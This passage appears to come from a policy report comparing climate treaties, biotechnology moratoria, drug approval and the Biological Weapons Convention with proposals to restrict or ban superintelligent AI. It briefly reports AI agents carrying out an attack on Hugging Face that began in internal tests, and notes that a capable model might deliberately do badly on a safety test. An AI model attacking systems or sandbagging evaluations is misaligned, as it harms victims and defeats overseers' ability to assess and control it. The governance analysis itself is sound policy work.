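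Taxes and subsidies within one country can't solve a problem that every country contributes to. Suppose there are ten identical countries. Cutting emissions costs a country $30 billion, and it brings a benefit of $5 billion to each of the ten, including the country that pays. One country's gain, in billions of dollars, is then:

| What the other nine do | It cuts emissions | It doesn't |
|---|---|---|
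| All nine cut | 10 × 5 − 30 = 20 | 9 × 5 = 45 |
| None of them cuts | 5 − 30 = −25 | 0 |

Whatever the others do, the country is $25 billion better off if it doesn't cut emissions. All ten countries reason the same way, so none of them cuts and none gains anything, although each would have gained $20 billion if they had all cut. Economists call this *free riding*.

A treaty works if it changes these costs and benefits. Members could restrict trade with countries outside the treaty, and a country would join if the restrictions cost it more than $25 billion. Engineers could also find a substitute that lowered the cost of cutting from $30 billion to $4 billion. Each country would then gain $1 billion from cutting even if no other country did (5 − 4 = 1).

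The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for industrialised countries but none for China or India. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against joining a treaty of that kind, and the United States never ratified it. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, announced in 2011 that it would leave, and it faced no penalty.

With the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments gave up on binding targets. Each country sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. Almost every country joined on those terms, though the United States left in 2020, came back in 2021 and left again in January 2026. The *Emissions Gap Report 2025* from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) projected 2.8°C of warming this century under current policies, compared with 3°C to 3.5°C when countries adopted the agreement. Some of that improvement would have happened anyway because solar power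 became so cheap, but nobody knows how much.

### Why the Montreal Protocol worked

Countries did far better with the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). These chemicals, used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol. Countries have stopped using about 99% of the substances it controls, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040.

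Four features of the problem and the treaty made this possible:

- *Few producers.* A small number of chemical companies made nearly all CFCs. The American company DuPont alone made about a quarter.
- *Substitutes.* Companies could develop replacements for most uses within a few years. DuPont expected to sell them, and it came out in favour of an international limit in 1986.
- *Trade measures.* Members stopped buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later stopped buying products that contained them.
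- *Payments.* Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, and richer ones set up a fund that has since paid out billions of dollars towards the cost of switching. China and India joined soon after the members agreed to create it.

The protocol also addressed an easier problem. Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, cites an official estimate that its controls would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits, mainly from fewer skin cancers, even if no other country took part. For Kyoto, he cites an estimate of $325 billion in costs to the United States and $12 billion in benefits. The Kyoto estimate is old and probably understates the damage from warming, but the difference is too large to be explained by the method of estimation. The United States was the largest producer of CFCs and had almost no reason to free ride, so good treaty design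 explains only part of the protocol's success.

Some producers did cheat, and scientists detected it without entering any factories. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries claimed to have stopped making it. A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell again.

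Economists have tried to bring the trade measures into climate policy. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), William Nordhaus proposed that countries with a common carbon price put a tariff on goods from all other countries. In his model, even small tariffs could attract many members. The European Union has come closest to this proposal. Since January 2026, it has applied a carbon charge to imports of steel, cement and some other goods, with the first payments due in 2027.

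### Geoengineering and the free driver

Free riding occurs because cutting emissions is expensive for whoever does it. Solar geoengineering has the opposite problem, because it is too cheap. A fleet of aircraft could spray reflective particles into the stratosphere to block a little sunlight and cool the planet. Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner (2018) estimated the cost at about $2.25 billion a year for the first 15 years, which dozens of governments could afford.

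Suppose one country wants no artificial cooling, a second wants half a degree and a third wants a degree and a half. If the third country cools the planet as much as it likes, all three get a degree and a half. Weitzman (2012), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, called such a country a *free driver*. The most eager country decides for everybody, unlike in free riding, where the least willing countries hold the others back.

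His remedy is a vote that requires a large majority. Say that each country loses 3 for every tenth of a degree of cooling beyond what it wants, and 1 for every tenth by which the cooling falls short. If s is the share of countries that want another tenth, the extra cooling does more good than harm when

s × 1 > (1 − s) × 3, so s > 75%.

A three-quarters majority would therefore stop the cooling at the right point. In Weitzman's model, such a rule achieves the same result as full cooperation. But it would work only if the eager country obeyed the vote and countries agreed beforehand on how much worse too much cooling is than too little.

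The danger remains even if every country wants the same thing. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) called this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. If ten countries each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that spraying is safe, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%.

Governments have mostly responded to solar geoengineering with restrictions. Members of the UN's biodiversity convention agreed on a non-binding moratorium in 2010. Church (2026) reports in *Développements récents en géo-ingénierie solaire* that in April the EU's member governments called for a further moratorium on deployment. In May UNEP concluded in a paper that the science doesn't support solar geoengineering as a climate solution, but called for more research. Church, who campaigns against geoengineering, objects to that call because she fears that research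 makes the technology look normal.

Tennessee, Florida and Louisiana have banned geoengineering. Some supporters of these laws believe the government already sprays chemicals from aircraft. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* argues against extending such bans to research, because research could also reveal the technology's flaws. A state ban gives residents little protection, because particles released elsewhere would still drift over the state.

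Private companies are going ahead with solar geoengineering. The start-up Stardust raised $60 million in 2025, and its investors are betting that governments will eventually pay to dim the sun. *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting* (Hiar, 2026) quotes a former UN official who thinks that policymakers are warming to the idea but won't yet admit it. Researchers, advocates and funders have also met privately, according to Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) adds that governments and companies increasingly seem to be seeking a strategic advantage over one another, while the rules lag behind.

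### Scientific advice for governments

Governments can hardly agree on a treaty if they disagree about the facts. For climate change they rely on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has 195 member states. Every five to seven years, hundreds of volunteer scientists review published research for the IPCC, which does no research of its own. Government delegates then go through the summary line by line until all accept it. This is slow, but a government that has approved the text can't easily dismiss it afterwards.

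The same procedure lets a few governments delay everyone else. Reuters' *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) describes almost three years of argument over when to publish the next set of reports. European countries and small island states want them before the UN climate talks of November 2028, when governments will review their progress. Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, China and Kenya want more time. Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026) describes the October meeting in Addis Ababa as the sixth failed attempt since 2024 to agree on a timetable. Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026) reports that members agreed on a 2027 budget on 4 December but put off the timetable again.

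Oil producers have an interest in delay, but others have different reasons to ask for more time. Kenya's representative, the climate scientist Joyce Kimutai, told Reuters that a very quick process would shut people out. Some scientists from poorer countries struggle to get time off from their jobs for unpaid IPCC work.

AI has two comparable bodies, and both work faster. Work on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* began after a summit in November 2023, when Britain asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full one in January 2025. An international panel advises Bengio, but governments don't have to approve the text.

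The UN General Assembly created the second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February, over the objections of the United States. According to the panel's *FAQ*, the panel must report every year, and the UN doesn't review or approve its findings. No country may have more than two members. The panel doesn't recommend policies, and it covers only non-military AI, which leaves out some of the uses that worry governments most.

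| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes | Hundreds of volunteer scientists | Experts working under one chair | 40 appointed members |
| Who has to agree | Every member state | The chair and the writers | The members, by broad consensus |
| How often | Every five to seven years | About once a year | Once a year, with short briefs in between |

Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, recounts in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that they wanted governments to have some say over the UN panel, while richer countries strongly opposed this. The IPCC's member states set its rules, whereas the UN panel has to write its own. Oweke also notes that four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complain in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary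 Report* that the panel hasn't shown how it keeps its independence.

The panel's main advantage is its speed. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites a finding that the length of some software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At those rates, the length grows three- to eightfold between annual reports. Over a six-year IPCC cycle, it would grow more than a thousandfold even at the slower rate, so the scientists would be describing systems that nobody used any more.

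The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can also respond to single events. On 21 September it published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a brief on the July attack by OpenAI's agents, about two months after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The brief warns that stopping this incident doesn't guarantee that people can reliably control AI agents, but it doesn't predict a severe loss of control. It is an unedited advance version, and such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the panel's annual reports.

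Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, so governments should not treat agreement between the two AI bodies as two fully independent opinions. No government had to approve either text, so any government can ignore both with little consequence.

### What carries over to AI

Governments can measure the emissions that cause climate change. A litre of petrol releases about 2.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide whoever burns it, so a government can tax the emissions by taxing the fuel. AI has no comparable unit of harm. A company can use the same amount of compute to train a model that finds new medicines or one that hacks into hospital computers, and a tax on compute would treat the two alike.

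Warming also builds up slowly. The world emits roughly 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, which adds about 0.02°C of warming. Eighteen years passed between Kyoto and Paris, and each year made the problem worse by a small and fairly predictable amount. Governments could therefore fail at Kyoto and try again, but they might not get a second attempt if they restrict a dangerous AI model a year too late.

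Blame is hard to assign for both climate damage and harm from AI, but for different reasons. Scientists know fairly well how much each country has emitted, but they can't say whose emissions caused a particular flood. When an AI agent breaks into a server, the victim may know exactly which server it broke into but not which company was running the agent. Liability and corrective taxes both depend on linking harm to whoever caused it, so a duty to report incidents matters more for AI than for carbon.

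AI development involves both free riding and free driving. A company that publishes a good safety method helps its competitors as well as itself, so each company has a reason to leave the work to the others. But a single developer that wrongly thinks its next model is safe can expose everyone to the consequences. Building the most capable models costs far more than spraying particles to cool the planet, which keeps the number of possible free drivers small for now. But an AI developer also expects to make large profits, unlike a country that sprays particles.

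Some of the conditions behind the Montreal Protocol do hold for AI. Few companies can train the most capable models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. A few countries control essential parts of the chip supply, so members of a treaty could refuse to sell chips to outsiders. They could also offer poorer countries access to AI models in return for joining, much as the ozone fund paid for new refrigerator factories.

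Two other conditions are missing. Air samples can't reveal a secret training run, so inspectors would need another way to find one. AI companies also have no equivalent of DuPont's replacement chemicals. Narrower systems could do some of the work people want from human-level AI, such as designing drugs, but nobody has a safe product that would do all of it. Without one, countries that joined an AI treaty would have to give up far more than members of the Montreal Protocol did.

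## What biotechnology shows about moratoria and case-by-case approval

Governments limited CFCs and carbon dioxide only after the damage had begun. Biologists have several times refrained from risky work before anyone was hurt, even though they had no safe substitute for it. In other cases governments have decided, either by banning a technology or by approving products one at a time.

### Recombinant DNA

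In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He postponed the experiment after another biologist, Robert Pollack, phoned to warn him that the hybrid might end up in bacteria that live in the human gut (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*).

New enzymes soon made it easy to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. In July 1974 Berg and ten other American scientists asked researchers everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. Nobody could enforce this request, but everyone complied, according to *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995).

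About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, in February 1975. They agreed to resume the work with safeguards such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, with stricter safeguards for experiments thought to be more dangerous. Only four or five people voted against the final statement, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted to lift the pause without such detailed restrictions. The next day, a committee of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

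NIH issued full guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them substantially at the end of 1978. By then, specialists had dismissed the fear that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could turn into a dangerous gut germ. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* notes that the revised guidelines suggested that anyone who wanted special precautions should have to justify them. The Congressional Research Service (1982) reported that about 80% of studies used the standard strain, and that in 1980 many of the scientists who worked with it no longer had to notify NIH. In July 1981 NIH's advisory committee voted to exempt research with that strain.

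Twenty years after Asilomar, Berg and Singer reported that millions of experiments had led to no documented hazard to public health. Both had helped to organise the meeting, so they had reason to judge it kindly. But the precautions probably delayed the field by no more than two or three years, which seems justified given that nobody could then rule out the danger. It helped that NIH could loosen its guidelines without waiting for Congress.

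Some scientists thought even this burden was too great. At an earlier meeting, Francis Black of Yale argued that safety precautions would use up grant money and delay the control of cancer, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. Others objected that biologists were deciding a public question among themselves. The rules also forced a Harvard team to fly to a British military laboratory in 1978 to work on the human insulin gene. Genentech, a new company, built the gene from chemicals instead, which was much less restricted under the guidelines, and made human insulin first.

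### Genetically modified crops

American regulators decided in 1986 to judge a genetically modified (GM) crop mainly by its traits, under the laws that already covered food, pesticides and plant pests. In Europe, the rules depend on how the crop was bred. A plant whose DNA was changed by treating seeds with chemicals can go on sale like any new variety, but a plant with the same change made by gene editing needs a special authorisation.

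In 1998 the EU stopped approving new GM crops, although no law required it to. A group of member governments blocked applications until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing, and approvals resumed only in 2004. In those six years, the world's area of GM crops grew from about 28 million to 81 million hectares. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay. Even after approvals resumed, European farmers grew hardly any GM crops except one type of insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain.

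The delay seems to have brought little safety. The US National Academies reviewed the evidence in 2016 and found no sign that food from GM crops was less safe than other food. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops*, Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim (2014) found that the crops had raised yields by 22% on average and reduced chemical pesticide use by 37%. Europeans could do without these gains, but poorer countries had more to lose, and European rules affected them too. When Zambia rejected American GM maize during a food shortage in 2002, one of its worries was losing exports to Europe.

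Golden rice is the best-known case of harmful delay. In 2000 Swiss and German scientists announced a rice that makes beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A shortage of the vitamin blinds and kills many children in poor countries. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman (2014), in *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition*, estimated that delay in India alone had caused the loss of at least 1.4 million years of life in about a decade.

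That estimate assumes that farmers could have planted the rice from 2002. Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover, in *Disembedding Grain* (2017), blame plant breeding more than regulation or protest for the delay, because breeders struggled to match the yields of the varieties farmers already grew. The 1.4 million figure is therefore probably too high, though regulation has stopped the rice since then. The Philippines approved it for farmers in 2021, and a court revoked the approval in 2024.

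The EU has now partly given up judging plants by method. In 2018 its highest court ruled that gene-edited plants fell under the GM rules of 2001. The European Commission proposed a change in 2023, and the new regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026, though it won't apply until July 2028. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) describes two categories:

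- Category 1 covers plants with a few changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. These escape the GM rules, but seed bags must carry a label and organic farmers may not use them.
- Category 2 covers everything else, including any plant edited to tolerate herbicides or produce an insecticide. These still need a risk assessment and an authorisation, and member states may ban their cultivation.

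NIH began to relax its guidelines within three years, but the EU will have taken ten years to act on a court ruling that many plant scientists considered mistaken from the start. The main difference is that NIH could change its guidelines itself, whereas the EU needed a majority of governments and of Parliament.

### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that later generations inherit the change. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis et al., 2020) found 75 countries that banned its use to start a pregnancy, five of them with possible exceptions, and none that expressly allowed it. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any application for a trial.

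He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, broke this restraint in 2018. He edited embryos to make the children resistant to HIV, although doctors already had a simple way to keep the fathers from passing on the virus. At an international summit, he announced the birth of twins, and a third child was born later. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and China tightened its law. *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025) reports that He Jiankui is editing genes again, without government support. No other birth from an edited embryo is publicly known.

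Investors are now testing the restraint. The American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million in 2025 to study whether embryo editing can be safe. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it had looked into working in countries with looser rules, such as the United Arab Emirates. In May 2025, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine and two scientific societies called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable human genome editing (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). They repeated the call in November in response to commercial efforts (ISCT, *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025).

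Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, give three reasons for waiting. Few couples need the technique, the ethical questions remain open, and nobody has shown that it is safe. One danger is that an edit reaches only some of an embryo's cells. The first reason is a large part of the case for waiting, because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have doctors test their embryos and choose a healthy one. Parents who wanted taller or cleverer children would be a much larger market. The organisations behind the moratorium also give up little, since their members mostly develop treatments for existing patients, and a scandal over edited babies could harm that business.

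### Research on dangerous pathogens

In 2011 two laboratories made a deadly bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Scientists call such work *gain-of-function* research, because it gives an organism a new ability. It might help prevent pandemics by showing which natural viruses to watch, but an accident could start one.

In October 2014 the US government stopped paying for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause covered about 20 projects, and officials later exempted several of them. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for such proposals. Only a handful of projects went through that review, and critics suspected that officials were defining the risky category too narrowly.

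A broader policy should have taken effect on 6 May 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, President Trump signed an order the day before that told officials to replace it within 120 days and to end federal funding of "dangerous" gain-of-function research. They missed the deadline. Reason (2025) reported that September that NIH seemed to be still funding risky work on viruses. The replacement, the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It works in two steps:

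1. Scientists may not use federal money to make a pathogen more harmful, more contagious or harder to treat if the result could seriously damage society.
2. If an experiment might have such a result, a single independent body reviews it first, normally within 90 days.

Scientists classify their own proposals, and a scientist who unexpectedly gets a dangerous result must stop and report it within 24 hours. Those who break the rules can lose federal research money for up to five years. Funding agencies check the declarations for proposals they are considering, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the "no danger" declarations each year. A false declaration that gets past the agency therefore has at least a three in four chance of not being audited that year.

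The ban has two large gaps. It doesn't cover privately funded laboratories that take no federal money, and the government concedes that closing this gap would require a new law. It also doesn't stop people from designing new pathogens on a computer, unless the work involves a country or organisation on an official list of concern. Microbiologists object that the ban may block useful research. The American Society for Microbiology's strategy chief would rather spend money on safer laboratories than risk banning research that helps to detect and treat disease (Infection Control Today, 2026).

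Nobody can say whether any of this has prevented an outbreak, because an accident that didn't happen can't be observed. The 2014 pause did stop the projects it covered, which is evidence that a government can halt research it funds, but doesn't show whether halting it was wise.

NIH also wants to replace the guidelines that grew out of Asilomar. A draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend their coverage from modified DNA to all research with biohazards, and reduce paperwork for low-risk research. It would apply to every project at an institution that receives any NIH money, whoever funds the project. This is an easy way for a funder to reach some private research, though a company that takes no grants can still ignore the rules.

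### Mirror life

Many molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarises the danger they described as disease in people, animals and plants. Natural predators might also be unable to digest the bacteria, leaving nothing to stop them from spreading.

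Some of these scientists had worked towards mirror life and then given it up. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, they don't believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria. ECOticias reports that two American foundations, Sloan and Renaissance Philanthropy, have refused to fund such work and that a UNESCO committee has recommended a moratorium. The American policy of July 2026 counts mirror organisms as dangerous, so federal money can't pay for them.

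The restraint has lasted two years, but it hasn't really been tested yet. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* cites scientists who think the technology is more than ten years away and would be expensive. Mirror life will become easier to develop, though. BBC Science Focus quotes the UN's scientific advisers, who found in March 2026 that the ability to develop it "is growing", since laboratories have already built several of the parts.

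Scientists disagree about whether to restrict those parts. Mirror-image proteins last longer in the body, which could make them good drugs, and chemists can make them without any mirror cell. Ting Zhu, who builds mirror-image molecules in China, argued in *Nature* in September 2025 against stopping that research. Restricting only the finished cell would not affect his work, but a government that waited until someone was close to making one might have very little time to act. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests starting with a code of conduct and promises from funders, and then regulating the key technologies. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) want the United States to work on laws and treaties at the same time because these take so long.

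### Drug approval

A company must prove that a new medicine is safe and works before selling it. The United States adopted the safety requirement in 1938, after a liquid antibiotic containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. Congress added proof of effectiveness in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies, mostly in Europe. Few of the victims were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, had refused to approve the drug without better evidence.

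Requiring approval also causes deaths, because patients die while they wait for drugs that work. Suppose ten new drugs are ready. Nine would each save 1,000 people a year, and the tenth would kill 6,000 a year until doctors noticed. Another year of tests would identify the bad drug, but 9,000 people would die waiting for the good ones. If doctors would otherwise notice the deaths after a year of sales, the tests would save only 6,000 people and wouldn't be worth the delay. If doctors would need two years, the tests would save 12,000 people and would be worth it.

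*Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson et al., 2008) examined the effects of faster drug approval after 1992, when drug companies began paying fees so that the FDA could hire more reviewers. It estimated that faster decisions saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn as unsafe led to the loss of at most 56,000. The benefit of speed clearly exceeded the harm, but the FDA mostly saved time on reading the evidence and still required trials, so the result doesn't imply that patients would be better off without trials. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter et al., 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later.

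How much proof a regulator should require before approving a drug depends on the patient's alternatives. A patient with an untreatable cancer has little to lose from trying an unproven drug. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated that for pancreatic cancer the FDA should accept roughly a one in four chance of approving an ineffective drug, ten times the chance it usually accepts.

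Drug trials work because researchers can give a medicine to some volunteers and not to others, and then count who recovers. Any harm falls mostly on the people who take it. Regulators licensing AI models would have to deal with harm to people outside any trial, and with effects of wide use that, as Gans argues, a trial can miss. Drug trials also take years, and developers would replace an AI model several times in that period. A short test can show whether a model will help someone attack a computer, so requiring proof before sale is more practical for specific dangers like this than for a model's general safety.

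### Why a treaty failed to stop Soviet biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids countries to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons. It took effect in March 1975, a month after the Asilomar meeting. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) compares the convention, which governments negotiated, with Asilomar, which individual scientists organised.

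The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and violated it from the start. In 1974, after signing it, the Soviet government founded Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people and developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. Biopreparat already existed when a Soviet delegate told his colleagues at the end of the Asilomar meeting that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community.

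The Biological Weapons Convention provides for no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Members may keep germs for medical and defensive research, and the same tanks can grow bacteria for vaccines or weapons. Soviet leaders suspected that the United States had only pretended to end its own programme in 1969, and without inspections neither side could reassure the other.

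In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet authorities blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it, and Russia admitted the cause only in 1992. The West learned about the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected in 1989.

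It is uncertain how much inspectors would have achieved. American and British experts visited several of the laboratories in 1991 and saw suspicious equipment, but their hosts denied everything. The United States rejected a draft inspection system in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheaters and expose commercial secrets. An AI treaty may therefore need to protect and reward insiders who report violations, as well as provide for inspections.

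### When restraint held, and whether AI meets the conditions

| Case | Value to whoever breaks the restraint | Shared professional norm | Control over funding | Visible breaches | Did restraint hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Small at the time | Strong | Strong | Partly | Yes, for seven months |
| Embryo editing | Small, but growing | Strong | Partial | Yes, if a child is born and someone tells | One known breach |
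| Pathogen research, 2014–17 | Small | Divided | Strong in public laboratories | Rarely | Yes, for the projects covered |
| Mirror bacteria | Almost none | Strong | Partial | Unknown | So far |
| Soviet weapons | Large, for the military | Overridden by the state | The violator was the funder | No | No |

There are too few cases to separate the effects of the four conditions, but restraint failed completely where the value was large and breaches were invisible.

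AI most clearly fails the condition of having little commercial value. In 1974 no company depended on recombinant DNA, and Genentech started two years later. AI companies have a great many paying customers, so asking them to stop resembles asking American seed companies to give up GM crops in the late 1990s. A narrower restriction would cost them much less. For example, the developers who left human viruses out of a genome model's training data probably lost few customers.

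A professional norm works when most people in a field agree on what is wrong and can punish violators. Molecular biologists in 1974 could do this because they relied on one another for grants, publication and invitations. They also gave up only a few kinds of experiment and knew that a meeting would soon reconsider the pause. AI researchers disagree far more about the danger, and a researcher shunned by colleagues can still find a well-paid job with a competitor. Most of them might agree on a specific rule, such as not testing hacking agents in an environment connected to the internet, but probably not on a rule against building more capable models.

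Public funders can't stop AI development the way NIH stopped flu experiments, because private investors pay for most of it. The closest equivalent to control over grants is control over advanced chips, which a few companies make and every frontier developer needs. A government with that control could slow even a developer that takes no government money. But a company can keep using chips for years after buying them, whereas a grant runs out.

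Some breaches of a ban are easier to see than others. He Jiankui announced the births that resulted from his experiment, whereas Biopreparat hid behind vaccine factories for fifteen years. Releasing an AI model is public, so a government would notice if a company broke a ban on release. Training a model, or using it inside the company, is much easier to hide. A ban on release alone would also not have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face, which began in internal tests.

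## Prohibiting human-level AI

A government that wants to prohibit human-level AI has to choose which activity to forbid. A law against releasing a model would still let a company train it, and even a law against training would let scientists work out how to do it. The government could ban AI research altogether, ban training above some threshold, halt development until a condition is met, or ban particular uses.

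Most current proposals target superintelligence rather than human-level AI. The two may be hard to separate in practice, because an AI that matched human researchers could help build its own successor. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) therefore want to stop development before AI can automate AI research, as they propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence.

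### Banning research

A ban on all AI research would need a definition of AI research. The mathematics behind a chatbot also helps radiologists to find tumours and banks to detect fraud, so a broad definition would outlaw much harmless work. Scientists could evade a narrow one by describing the same project as statistics or neuroscience. An American ban on publishing ideas would probably also face a constitutional challenge on free-speech grounds.

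None of the main proposals goes that far. Scher and colleagues would ban only research that leads towards superintelligence or makes their agreement harder to verify. They include research because better algorithms can make AI more capable even without more chips. Enforcement would depend partly on interviews and whistleblowers, because scientists can develop ideas with little equipment.

Even this narrower ban would be hard to apply. A method that halves the cost of training a translation program may do the same for a dangerous system. Gan (2026) adds in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that legitimate safety research can make models more capable, so a ban could stop some of the work that might eventually make AI safe.

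### Banning training above a threshold

Training is easier to define because it uses a measurable amount of compute. Proposals count this in operations, meaning single steps of arithmetic. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted an early treaty of this kind. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, which the United States and China would lead, sets these limits:

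- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, a developer needs approval and inspectors monitor the training.
- Below 10^22 operations, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100s (a common AI chip made by Nvidia), or the equivalent, together outside a monitored site. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

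People could keep using existing models, but the ban would start well below the frontier. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, and anyone can download either. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous, and they think setting the limit too high would do far more harm than setting it too low.

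A developer can also improve a model after its main training run, or let it use more compute to answer each question. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports disagreement about whether a threshold should count the compute used in either way. A company can stay below a threshold that counts only the main run by keeping that run small and doing most of the training later. But if the threshold counts all compute, a popular chatbot could cross it just by answering its customers' questions.

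A threshold based on capability would address the danger more directly. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. Regulators would have to decide which fields count and how to measure human ability in each.

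They would also have to recognise such a system early enough. Developers can test a model only after at least partly training it, and a capable model might deliberately do badly on a test. To allow for late detection, the bill also restricts systems that could help to create superintelligence, which, read broadly, could include an ordinary coding assistant.

### Pausing until a condition holds

Lawmakers who impose a moratorium don't have to decide for good, but they do have to specify what ends it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading company paused. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause made little sense at the time. He compares studying the alignment of those early models to studying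 human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn far more about what goes wrong from today's models.

In October 2025 the same institute organised a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon among the signatories. More than 50,000 people had signed when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* covered the statement. The statement doesn't specify who would decide whether scientists agree. Experts' estimates of the danger range from well under 1% to more than half, so they may not agree for a very long time.

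The Sanders–Casar bill has a more concrete condition. Its ban would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had made safety rules. During the ban, companies couldn't train, modify or fine-tune systems trained with at least 10^25 operations (fine-tuning is further training for a particular purpose), or release any that were still unreleased. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

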